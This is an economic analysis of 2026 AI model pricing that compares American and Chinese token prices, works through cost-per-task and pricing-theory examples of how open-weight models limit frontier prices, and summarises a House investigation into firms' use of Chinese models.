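The American prices below are the companies' own, taken from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and its help page for the small GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*, and Google Cloud's price list. DeepSeek's prices come from its *Models & Pricing* page, and Kimi K3's from a guide on Moonshot's product site (Kimi, 2026). Blanco (2026), in *Precios API modelos chinos IA 2026*, checked Kimi K3.1 Pro's official price on 29 October. The GLM-5.2 prices come from *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI article, and match the GLM-5.1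 prices on Z.ai's own *Pricing* page in May. All prices are in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Developer | Input | Cached input | Output | Price as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | 1 December |
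| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 | October |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | November |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | November |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 3.00 | 0.30 | 15.00 | July |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.00 | – | 10.00 | October |
| Qwen4-Max (closed) | Alibaba | 1.50 | – | 4.50 | November |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 1.40 | 0.26 | 4.40 | July |
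| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak | DeepSeek | 1.32 | 0.044 | 3.96 | September |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | DeepSeek | 0.66 | 0.022 | 1.98 | September |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, peak | DeepSeek | 0.44 | 0.014 | 1.32 | September |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, off-peak | DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.007 | 0.66 | September |

DeepSeek charges more during the Chinese working day, when its servers are busiest. DeepSeek (2026) announced this scheme with the finished V4-Pro, and the new prices took effect on 16 August. Peak hours run from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday. These hours fall in the evening and early morning in New York, so an American firm that sends requests during office hours pays the off-peak rate.

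V4 Pro's price has changed more than any other in the table. It launched in April at $3.48 per million output tokens. Zieminski (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, dates a 75 percent cut to 22 May, which lowered the output price to the $0.87 that Fortune quoted. The August change raised it to $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at peak. Fable 5.2 now costs 20 times as much as V4 Pro off-peak and 10 times as much at peak.

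Moonshot has moved furthest from the old pattern of cheap Chinese models. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same per token as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, the mid-priced American models, and a quarter as much as the best models from the same American companies. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhou (2026) describes at least one Chinese lab as betting that frontier capability should command frontier prices, which fits Moonshot. At the cheap end, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna now has a lower list price than DeepSeek V4 Flash, after price cuts. A later section examines the causes of those cuts.

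### From the list price to the buyer's bill

The cached-input column often matters most. An AI agent works in steps, and at each step its software sends the model the whole conversation so far, including all earlier files and results. The provider can store and reuse its processing of the earlier text, which saves computing, and it charges much less for that part. Moonshot charges a tenth of the normal input rate, OpenAI a twentieth for its newest models, and DeepSeek a thirtieth for V4 Pro. Huxiu's *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026) puts Kimi K3's cache-hit rate, the share of input that the provider can reuse, above 90 percent. At 90 percent, K3's average input price is $0.57 per million tokens, compared with a list price of $3.

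Buyers who can wait also pay less. Anthropic halves its prices for work submitted in batches, and Kimi's *Model Pricing* sets batch rates for K3 and K3.1 Pro at 60 percent of the standard price. But Anthropic adds 10 percent if a customer requires requests to stay on US servers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI charge extra to write text to the cache. Gemini 4 Carbon cost half its present price until a promotion ended on 30 November.

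Large customers negotiate unpublished discounts, and some get free tokens. Marty Kausas, who runs the customer-support company Pylon, told the Wall Street Journal that one vendor had given Pylon about $1.6 million in free tokens this year, ChinaTechNews reported. List prices therefore overstate what some buyers pay American companies, but outsiders cannot see by how much.

Analysts sometimes combine input and output prices into a blended price. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, assumed nine input tokens for every output token and found that the median open-weight frontier model in July was only about 15 percent cheaper than GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was roughly 90 percent cheaper. The result depends heavily on the assumed ratio and on whether the calculation includes caching.

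### The cost per finished task

A buyer can avoid choosing a blend by counting the tokens that its own tasks use:

cost per finished task = (U × p_U + C × p_C + O × p_O) / s

U, C and O are the numbers, in millions, of uncached input, cached input and output tokens in an average attempt. The p terms are their prices per million tokens, and s is the success rate, the share of attempts that finish the task. If a model succeeds half the time, the buyer pays for an average of two attempts per finished task.

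A coding agent might use 200,000 uncached input tokens, 2 million cached tokens and 50,000 output tokens in one attempt at a task. The prices are the ones CAISI used in its report of 1 May 2026.

| Part of the attempt | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 uncached input tokens | $0.348 (at $1.74) | $0.150 (at $0.75) |
| 2 million cached input tokens | $0.029 (at $0.0145) | $0.150 (at $0.075) |
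| 50,000 output tokens | $0.174 (at $3.48) | $0.225 (at $4.50) |
| One attempt | $0.551 | $0.525 |

The two models cost nearly the same per attempt, with V4 Pro slightly more expensive. V4 Pro's output was 23 percent cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini's and its cached input 81 percent cheaper, but its uncached input cost more than twice as much. A slightly different mix of tokens would make V4 Pro the cheaper model. If the attempt used 100,000 output tokens, for example, it would cost $0.73 with V4 Pro and $0.75 with GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro would also cost less per finished task if it finished about 63 tasks for every 60 that GPT-5.4 mini finished in the same number of attempts.

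The same attempt on V4 Pro cost $0.14 at June and July prices. Since August it has cost $0.55 at peak, the same as in April, and $0.28 off-peak. The attempt costs nearly the same on GLM-5.2 ($1.02) as on GPT-6.2 Sol ($1.10), because GLM-5.2's output is less than half the price of Sol's but its cached input is more than twice the price. On Fable 5.2 the attempt costs $4.00.

Counting only tokens, V4 Pro at off-peak prices would cost less per finished task than Fable 5.2 even if V4 Pro succeeded 7 percent of the time and Fable 90 percent. But someone also has to check the work. Suppose an engineer spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, and V4 Pro succeeds half the time. The cost per finished task is then ($0.28 + $5) / 0.5, or about $10.55, for V4 Pro and ($4 + $5) / 0.9, or $10, for Fable. Cheap models have their largest advantage on work that a computer can check, and on easy work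 where both models rarely fail. The formula also assumes that a retry might succeed, which isn't true of tasks beyond the model's ability.

### What testers found

When CAISI tested V4 Pro, it compared the model's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini on tasks that both solved, multiplying the tokens each model used by its developer's prices. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more.

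The small GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model in the comparison because CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. This rule makes sense for a buyer who wants V4 Pro's level of ability at the lowest price, and the two models had similar overall ratings. But the comparison doesn't show how much a buyer who now uses GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.6 would save by switching, because the rule excluded the more expensive models.

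The comparison also leaves out failed attempts, so it does not quite measure the cost per finished task. That probably matters little on SWE-Bench Verified, where the two models solved 74 and 73 percent of the tasks. CAISI excluded PortBench because its cost method could not yet handle that benchmark's scoring, and it excluded ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. Five of the seven remaining benchmarks were science and mathematics questions, which have short inputs, so V4 Pro's high price for uncached input had little effect on its cost there.

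DeepSeek cut all three of V4 Pro's token prices by 75 percent three weeks after CAISI published its evaluation. At the new prices, V4 Pro would have been 65 to 88 percent cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on the same tasks until mid-August. Cost comparisons between these models can go out of date faster than comparisons of their abilities.

Artificial Analysis measures the cost per task on its Intelligence Index for many more models. In July Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, GPT-5.6 Sol $1.04, Opus 4.8 $1.80, GLM-5.2 $0.32 and V4 Pro $0.04, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. K3's output tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but its cost per task was only 10 percent lower, so K3 must have used more tokens. V4 Pro was much cheaper than the others, and would have been even if it had solved half as many tasks.

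The advantage is less secure among small models. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that after OpenAI's summer price cuts, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.03 per task on the same index and GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.05, with nearly equal scores. In August, DeepSeek multiplied V4 Flash's off-peak rates by between 1.6 and 2.5, which would raise its cost to roughly $0.05 to $0.08 per task and eliminate the saving. OpenAI has since halved Luna's input price with GPT-6 Luna.

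### Hosts and the cost of computing

Inference hosts run the same weights, so customers can switch hosts and get nearly identical answers, and a host that charges well above its costs will lose business to one that charges less. This competition pushes the price towards the cost of the chips, electricity and staff needed to run the model, plus a normal profit. Hosts do not need to recover the cost of training, because the developer has already paid it. Closed models face no such price pressure from rival hosts.

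GLM-5.2's prices fit this account fairly well. Z.ai charges $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output. Doubleword, a host that specialises in work that can wait, charges $0.93 and $3.00 for immediate answers, about a third less, and $0.47 and $1.50 for batches. It also sells Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6 for less than Moonshot does. But the price tracker AI Stats lists AtlasCloud and Cloudflare at exactly Z.ai's prices and Baseten slightly above them. Buyers value speed, reliability and existing contracts, so hosts can keep some margin.

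Two cases fit less well. Doubleword charges the same real-time price for Kimi K3 as Moonshot AI, $3 and $15. K3's licence lets small and medium-sized companies run the model but restricts large cloud companies from selling it as a service, according to Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026). A developer can therefore publish its weights and still keep out the hosts best able to undercut it. DeepSeek's MIT licence has no such restriction, yet in June the host WaveSpeed was charging $1.84 and $3.66 for V4 Pro, more than four times DeepSeek's own price. WaveSpeed's rates were about 5 percent above DeepSeek's April prices, so it may not have followed the May cut. Alternatively, perhaps few hosts could have matched DeepSeek's price without losing money.

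There is little evidence about the developers' own costs. Huxiu puts gross margins on Chinese API sales at 20 to 40 percent, which implies costs of 60 to 80 cents per dollar of revenue. In June, Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) cited an unnamed industry insider who said DeepSeek's price was nearing the cost of the electricity alone. A price that low would not pay for the chips, so if the insider was right, DeepSeek was not earning a 20 to 40 percent margin before its August price increase. One anonymous remark in a state newspaper is weak evidence, and a later section discusses whether Chinese prices are subsidised.

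### When self-hosting pays

A firm that runs a model itself pays a mostly fixed cost instead of a charge per token, because the hardware must hold all the weights in fast memory however few requests arrive. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and takes about 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so six chips can hold the weights, and a standard eight-chip server leaves room for the text being processed. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, needs at least twelve H200s or a server with newer chips. Firms can rent such machines in the cloud, as CAISI did to run V4 Pro on H200 and B200 chips.

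The break-even volume is the monthly cost of the hardware divided by what a host would charge for each task. Z.ai would charge $1.02 for the coding attempt above on GLM-5.2, so if an eight-chip server rents for a round $20,000 a month, a firm would need about 19,600 attempts a month, or some 650 a day, to break even. If the firm could buy V4 Pro at off-peak prices instead, it would need almost 73,000 a month. Employing an engineer to look after the system could easily double the fixed cost and therefore the break-even volume.

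The firm must also keep the server busy. Eight hours a day on 22 working days is only about a quarter of the month, but the firm pays for the server all month. Developers and hosts spread their costs over customers in many time zones, and Huxiu reports that Chinese providers can keep their chips more than 70 percent busy. At those rates of use, the same server costs a firm that runs it only in office hours nearly three times as much per token. Providers offer off-peak and batch discounts because a seller with idle chips gains from any price above the cost of the extra electricity.

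For the largest models, self-hosting saves money mainly for firms with heavy, steady workloads, such as processing documents around the clock. Other firms may still accept the extra cost to keep their data in-house. But a small model such as Qwen4-35B-A3B can run on a workstation a firm already owns, where further tokens cost little more than electricity.

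## How a cheaper, weaker rival limits the leader's price

A company with the better model can charge more than its rivals, but only by as much as buyers value the difference. Economists worked out the basic theory of this kind of competition around 1980, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply similar reasoning to open and closed AI models. The claim that open weights cap frontier prices assumes that buyers regard open and closed models as substitutes, can switch between them, and lose little quality on most work by switching, and that hosts compete hard enough to keep the open models cheap.

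### Competition between products of different quality

Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, give each buyer a number θ that measures how much the buyer cares about quality. A buyer who pays p for a product of quality q gains θq − p. Between two qualities, the buyer chooses the lower one only if it is cheaper by more than θ times the difference in quality. The seller in their theory is a monopolist with a range of products. Its cheap versions draw customers away from its expensive ones, so it makes the cheap versions worse than competing sellers would, which lets it charge more for the expensive ones.

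American AI companies sell ranges of this kind, from small models to flagships. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports 200-fold price differences within a single vendor's range, about ten times what cost differences could explain. A company can price its own small model so that it takes few customers from the flagship, but it can't control the price of a model that other firms download and sell close to cost.

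Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, study rival firms that choose first whether to enter a market, then a quality, then a price. Running costs are zero, and buyers' incomes are spread evenly between a lowest income a and a highest income b, with b between two and four times a. Only two firms end up with customers, and they choose different qualities. If they chose the same quality, each would undercut the other until both prices reached zero. When the qualities are close, the better firm's revenue is

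((2b − a)/3)² × (u₂ − u₁)/u₂,

where u₂ is the quality of its product and u₁ the quality of its rival's. Revenue falls towards zero as u₁ approaches u₂. The weaker firm would also earn nothing if it caught up completely, so it does best to stay some way behind.

That last result does not apply to open-weight models. In the theory, the weaker firm sets its own price and profits from the gap, but many hosts can sell the same open model, and none of them controls its price.

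### The leader's best price

Suppose that each buyer has one task and must use either the frontier model or the open one. Let Δ be the quality gap, meaning the extra value in dollars that the frontier model gives to the buyer who cares most about quality. Other buyers get θ × Δ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. If the frontier model costs p per task and competition among hosts holds the open model's price at c_O, a buyer pays for the frontier model only if

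θΔ ≥ p − c_O.

If θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of buyers who choose the frontier model is 1 − (p − c_O)/Δ. The leader spends c_F to serve each one, so its profit per buyer in the market is

π = (p − c_F) × [1 − (p − c_O)/Δ].

A slightly higher price earns more from every customer who stays and loses the few who leave. At the best price these effects cancel out, so the derivative of π is zero:

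1 − (p − c_O)/Δ − (p − c_F)/Δ = 0.

Solving for p gives

p* = (Δ + c_O + c_F)/2,

and the mark-up over the leader's cost is

p* − c_F = (Δ + c_O − c_F)/2.

If the quality gap or the open model's price falls by a dollar, the leader's most profitable price therefore falls by 50 cents. The table uses invented figures in dollars per task.

| Case | Δ | c_O | c_F | p* | Mark-up | Leader's share of buyers |
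|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6.50 | 4.50 | 45% |
| Open model's price halves | 10.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 6.25 | 4.25 | 42.5% |
| Quality gap halves | 5.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 40% |
| Quality gap almost closes | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 17% |

If the open model were free, the leader would still charge $6.00 in the first case. When the gap is large compared with running costs, improving the open model lowers the leader's price much more than making it cheaper does. Once the gap is no larger than the extra cost of running the frontier model (c_F − c_O), the leader cannot sell at a profit.

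The same figures show how much the open model saves buyers of the frontier model. Suppose the buyer who values the frontier model most would pay $30 for its work and $20 for the open model's. With no rival at all, buyers would have to choose between the frontier model and nothing, and the leader's best price would be ($30 + $2)/2, or $16. The open model lowers that price by $9.50, to $6.50, although the leader's customers never use it. Real leaders also have closed rivals, so $9.50 is the most the open model could be responsible for in this example.

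The result depends heavily on how much buyers differ in the value they place on the gap. Suppose instead that 80 percent of buyers value the gap at $1 and 20 percent value it at $10, with the costs in the first row. The leader would have to charge $2 to win every buyer, which would only cover its cost. It earns far more by charging $11 and selling only to the 20 percent. If the open model then improves until the larger group sees no gap at all, the leader's price stays at $11. An open model that gets better at easy work does not lower the leader's price if the leader has already stopped competing for that work.

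The frontier model's price also depends on the open model being sold at a competitive price. If a single firm sold the weaker model and set its price to maximise profit, and every buyer still had to use one of the two, the prices in the first case would be $8.33 for the frontier model and $4.67 for the weaker one. A developer can become the only seller of its next model by keeping it closed. In *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), a formal model of that decision, a developer does better by closing its model once its quality passes a threshold, though a stronger rival makes closing less valuable.

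The formula assumes that everyone buys one model or the other, but it still holds if some people buy neither, as long as the buyer who is undecided between the two models would rather use the open one than nothing. It also assumes that extra quality always has some value, which is a more serious simplification. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) includes a version in which a model is worth buying only above a minimum quality. For such tasks, the frontier model's premium disappears as soon as the open model reaches that minimum.

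### A support ticket and a porting job

In practice θ describes a task better than it describes a buyer, since the same firm has easy and hard work. If a finished task is worth V dollars and the two models succeed with probabilities s_F and s_O, the most a buyer should pay for the frontier model above the open model's price is

V × (s_F − s_O).

Suppose solving a customer-support ticket is worth $2, and the frontier model solves 92 percent of tickets while the open model solves 88 percent. The frontier model is then worth 8 cents more per ticket ($2 × 0.04). At the latest list prices and without caching, a ticket that takes 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost 12 cents on Claude Fable 5.2 and a little under 1 cent on DeepSeek V4 Pro off-peak. Fable would cost about 11 cents more, so it would be too expensive for this work.

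Suppose a firm needs a program rewritten in another language, and the work is worth $200 to it. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of such work, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent. If the scores were success rates, GPT-5.5 would be worth a premium of $68 ($200 × 0.34). This is only a rough figure because PortBench gives partial credit, but even a large error would leave it well above the difference in token charges, which was $3.72 for the coding attempt in the previous section ($4.00 on Fable 5.2 and $0.28 on V4 Pro).

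The cost of a failure can matter as much as the value of a success. If a wrong answer to a support ticket leads to a $10 refund, each extra percentage point of reliability is worth 12 cents instead of 2, and the premium the leader can charge rises from 8 cents to 48.

### Routing

A firm does not have to choose one model for all its tickets. Routing can take the form of a cascade, in which software sends each task to the cheap model first, checks the answer and passes the failures to the frontier model. If the open model costs 5 cents a ticket and succeeds 88 percent of the time, and the frontier model costs 60 cents, the average cost is

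5 + 0.12 × 60 = 12.2 cents.

That is a fifth of the cost of sending every ticket to the frontier model. If the frontier model solves every ticket that the open one solves, the cascade also matches the frontier model's 92 percent success rate.

A cascade, which tries the cheap open model first and uses the leader's model only if that fails, saves money if c_O + k < s_O × p. Here c_O is the open model's cost per attempt, k is the cost of checking its answer, s_O is its success rate, and p is the leader's price. In this case the open model succeeds often enough that checking could cost almost 48 cents per attempt before the savings disappeared. Automatic tests can check the porting job at little cost, so a cascade would save money there even at a 44 percent success rate. It would not save money if an engineer had to spend $5 worth of time checking every attempt.

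The calculation holds only if someone can tell which answers are wrong. The software cannot distinguish a fluent but mistaken reply from a correct one, so the 12 failures in every 100 tickets go to customers. Having the frontier model redo every ticket as a check would cost 65 cents a ticket, more than using it alone. The firm must then choose one model. The frontier model costs $55 more per 100 tickets and prevents four failures, so it is worth buying only if a failure costs the firm more than $13.75.

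Routing can let cheap models take most of the work without lowering the frontier price. Without error detection, a firm would pay at most 13 cents to run a $2 ticket on the frontier model, which is the open model's 5 cents plus the 8-cent premium. With error detection, the firm calls the frontier model only for the 12 tickets in 100 that the open model has failed. The frontier model solves four of those, so each call is worth a third of $2, or about 67 cents. The open model doesn't hold this price down because it is no longer an alternative for these tickets. If serving a ticket costs the leader 10 cents, its profit averaged over all tickets in the market is 3 cents when it sells to everyone at 13 cents and nearly 7 cents when it sells only the difficult tickets at 67 cents. In this example the leader makes more money at the higher price even though it loses 88 percent of its volume.

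Some companies already divide their work in this way. In July, Axios quoted an AI investor who predicted that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries, and OpenAI or Anthropic perhaps the other 5 percent. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses older data, found little sign that firms routinely split work between models. More than half used a single model in any given month, and most of those that used several sent over 90 percent of their tokens to one.

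### Are the models substitutes?

Nearly all the direct evidence comes from OpenRouter, where developers can change models by editing one line of code. This makes switching easier for them than for most buyers, and large firms with negotiated contracts hardly appear in the data. If even OpenRouter's customers do not treat open and closed models as close substitutes, other buyers are unlikely to.

Prices suggest that buyers do not treat open and closed models with equal benchmark scores as interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues compared models with equal scores on the Artificial Analysis index and found open ones about 87 percent cheaper, but open models still made up a minority of tokens. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found many customers paying for a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and higher-scoring. They estimated that switching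 in those cases would have saved buyers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025, but they extrapolated from a marketplace that carries just under 1 percent of the market and left out the cost of switching.

These customers may be making a mistake, or they may care about something that benchmarks miss. The longer lag of open models on private tests partly supports the second explanation. If so, buyers perceive a larger gap than the index measures, and the frontier price can be higher than the index would suggest.

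Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied how new models affect the use of existing ones. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama did not visibly change. Fradkin concludes that models also differ horizontally, meaning that customers disagree about which is better, so a seller can keep customers without having the best model. The study covers only three releases in three months, and other events at the time could have hidden some switching.

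*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) points to open models gaining and losing use in one marketplace as their relative price and abilities change, which is evidence of competition. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) models demand from buyers who choose among closed models and an open-weight alternative sold at the cost of running it. In this theory, a closed model loses share as the open alternative improves, even if its closed competitors don't change.

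Zhang and colleagues base their estimates on 261 model versions sold on OpenRouter between February 2024 and May 2026. An advantage of one standard deviation in measured capability multiplies a model's share of tokens by about 15, while a 10 percent price cut raises that share by only about 7 percent. If customers responded so little to price, a company could always earn more by charging more, so the true response is probably stronger. They acknowledge that their estimate of the price response is too low if expensive models have advantages that benchmarks do not measure. They represent the outside alternative with free tiers and small or unmatched models, so their estimates do not isolate the effect of the main Chinese models.

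Open models may constrain prices even with a small market share. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a credible open release can limit a closed seller's price even if nobody switches, because customers can threaten to. The formula for p* likewise includes the open model's price and quality but not its sales. But the threat is credible only if customers would actually switch, and Nagle and Yue's findings give some reason to doubt that they would.

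Researchers disagree about whether sellers of closed models cut prices when a strong open model appears. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that each major open release led to measurable price cuts by closed competitors, while Zhang and colleagues find that rivals mostly take customers from existing models whose list prices do not change.

### Can buyers switch?

Switching costs add to the premium that the leader can charge. Suppose a firm would have to spend $50,000 to move its support system to an open model. If it handles a million tickets a year, that is 5 cents a ticket in the first year, so the firm would pay up to 13 cents extra per ticket for the frontier model that year instead of 8. At ten million tickets, the switching cost adds only half a cent. Large users have the most to gain from switching and the strongest position in negotiations.

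Nagle told MIT Sloan that companies build "a whole ecosystem" around a closed model, so moving to an open one is costly in the short run even if it saves money later. Much of that ecosystem is knowledge of how the particular model behaves. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of lock-in with a two-period theory. An established developer sets a licence fee and decides how much technical information and tooling to share. A firm adapts the model for its users and learns to do so more cheaply over time, then decides whether to switch when a competing model arrives.

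The developer's best fee depends on how much the firm learns from using the model. If the firm learns little, the developer charges a high fee while it can and lets the firm leave. If the firm learns enough, the developer charges a low fee at first, because the experience the firm gains will keep it as a paying customer later. The prospect of a rival can thus lower today's price even for customers who never switch. Xu and colleagues also find that a firm is harder to keep if its experience carries over to another model. Tools that work with any model, such as standard APIs and reusable test suites, should therefore make open weights a stronger constraint on price.

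### How much work needs the best model?

A model well below the frontier is good enough for much of what people buy. Demirer and colleagues found that in December 2025 nine-tenths of OpenRouter's tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less on the Artificial Analysis index, when the best model scored above 0.7. The average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation.

Zhang and colleagues find the same pattern in buyers' choices. They estimate the effect of capability on a model's share at 3.0 for programming, between 1.5 and 2.3 for most other uses, and 0.5 for trivia, where the error margin includes zero. Programming, where buyers care most about quality, was also the platform's largest use, with half of the classified tokens. A frontier company's exposure can therefore differ depending on whether it is measured by share of tasks or share of spending.

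*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes a similar division, with closed models serving expensive, high-value work and open models serving large volumes of cheap work. This pattern matches the example in which the leader gives up the easy work and keeps its price. Across models, total use has little relation to price, which the study interprets as a sign that closed sellers keep their pricing power for critical applications. But a comparison across models cannot show how customers would react if one seller changed its price, because a model's quality raises both its price and its use.

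### Do hosts compete?

Demirer and colleagues counted 27 inference providers on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. Fourteen open models had at least ten providers each, but 137 had only one, so providers compete mainly to serve the popular models.

Even for identical weights, prices varied widely from host to host. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host charging 1 percent more than the others loses only a little over 1 percent of its tokens in the short run. It would lose all of them if customers saw the hosts as equivalent. Speed explains some of this, since some hosts produce text more than five times as fast as others running the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which measured hosted models in late 2025, found more uniform listed prices but large differences in speed, the length of text that hosts accept and how they handle errors.

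The price a reliable host charges is therefore what limits the leader's price, and it can be well above the lowest listed price. Where a licence keeps large cloud companies from hosting the model, as Kimi K3's does, the $8.33 case, in which one firm controls the weaker product's price, may describe the market better than the $6.50 case.

### Capacity, brand, data terms and subscriptions

The formula assumes that the leader can serve every customer it attracts. If it has enough chips for only 30 percent of the buyers in the first case, it should raise the price until only 30 percent want the model. That price is c_O + Δ × 0.7, or $8.00, instead of $6.50. A chip shortage among the open model's hosts has a similar effect, because they cannot take the leader's customers and the open model's price rises above its running cost.

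A trusted brand lets the leader charge more, as a larger quality gap would. Nagle and Yue list brand, trust and an aversion to foreign models among the likely reasons customers stay with closed models, but they could not separate these from switching costs. Data terms can raise the price of using the open model, because a buyer who will not send prompts to a Chinese company has to compare the frontier price with an American host's price, which may be well above the developer's own.

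Subscriptions make token prices even less useful for comparison. A programmer on a flat monthly plan pays nothing extra for each task until reaching the plan's limit, so using an open model at 5 cents a task saves money only if the programmer cancels or moves to a cheaper plan. Nagle and Yue exclude subscription products from their study, and OpenRouter's data cannot show how open models affect them. Products that bundle a model with other services are even harder to compare. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which also covers Kimi K3, concludes that competition from open models mainly affects the model itself and has less effect on the services around it. Companies that earn most of their money from model access would be affected first.

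Other closed models limit the leader's price too. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) counts eight American and Chinese developers that offer the best available combination of quality and price at some point, up from two developers three years earlier. It finds that each stays in that position for only a few months. On the porting job, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. A buyer should therefore pay at most $36 more for GPT-5.5 than for Opus 4.6. If the two American models cost about the same to run, competition between them keeps GPT-5.5's premium well below the $68 that DeepSeek's model alone would allow.

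## How many US firms use Chinese models, and for which work

Nobody has counted the American firms that use Chinese AI models. In one set of spending records from July 2026, about 6 percent of firms that buy AI paid for a service offering open models. In one software company's logs from April, a third of AI teams had run an open model. Neither figure separates Chinese models from other open models. Use of open models is also hard to track, because a firm can download one, run it on American servers and never deal with its developer. The best evidence on individual firms comes from a congressional investigation that obtained documents from three.

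### The House investigation

The House Committee on Homeland Security, chaired by Andrew Garbarino, and the House Select Committee on China, chaired by John Moolenaar, opened a joint investigation in April 2026. The Republican chairmen wrote on 29 April to the short-term rental platform Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They added the food delivery company DoorDash on 31 July. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) explains that, besides security, they wanted to know whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

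The public already knew that Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash used Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had praised Alibaba's Qwen as "fast and cheap", a developer had found a Chinese model inside Cursor, and DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang had described its use of Moonshot's Kimi on X. The three cases therefore show how firms use Chinese models but not how many do. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House committees call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive".

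In the letter to Airbnb, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the Select Committee made eight requests and allowed two weeks for the answers. They asked for:

- every Chinese model that Airbnb had deployed, tested or considered, and whether it ran the model itself, used an outside host or called the developer's API
- any internal comparison with non-Chinese models on cost, performance or risk
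- any communications with Chinese developers
- the amount of customer data that each model had processed, month by month

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) wrote to Anysphere to ask which models it had considered before choosing Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and about its dealings with Moonshot and the host Fireworks AI. The committee's questions to DoorDash were the most useful for a study of prices. In that letter, it asked for monthly requests, tokens and running costs for every Chinese model DoorDash had used since January 2025, the economic reasons for choosing each one, and any plan for replacing it (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026).

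All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees also received classified briefings, consulted the Chinese developers' American competitors, and held closed-door roundtables with agencies, industry and academics. They published a 50-page report on 20 November, with a separate classified annex.

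The report is political, and its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems. Its company figures are still fairly credible, since Airbnb and DoorDash had reason to downplay their use of Chinese models and the chairmen had reason to exaggerate it.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on a service provider's servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

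This work resembles the support ticket in the previous section. If each conversation and summary took 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the two jobs together would cost about $39,600 a day on Claude Fable 5.2 at November's list prices, and about $500 on OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna. Airbnb is unlikely to use Fable to summarise phone calls, so Qwen is probably displacing a small American model there. This use therefore puts pressure on the price of small models and little on the price of the flagships.

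DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had tried or downloaded models from at least six Chinese companies. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a way it called "non-trivial", meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving. That threshold is low. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's off-peak price, $5,000 pays for about 18,000 of the coding attempts costed earlier, and 25 families at the minimum would total only $125,000. The 25 deployments show that many Chinese models had passed DoorDash's approval process, and the company thought it could replace most of them almost immediately.

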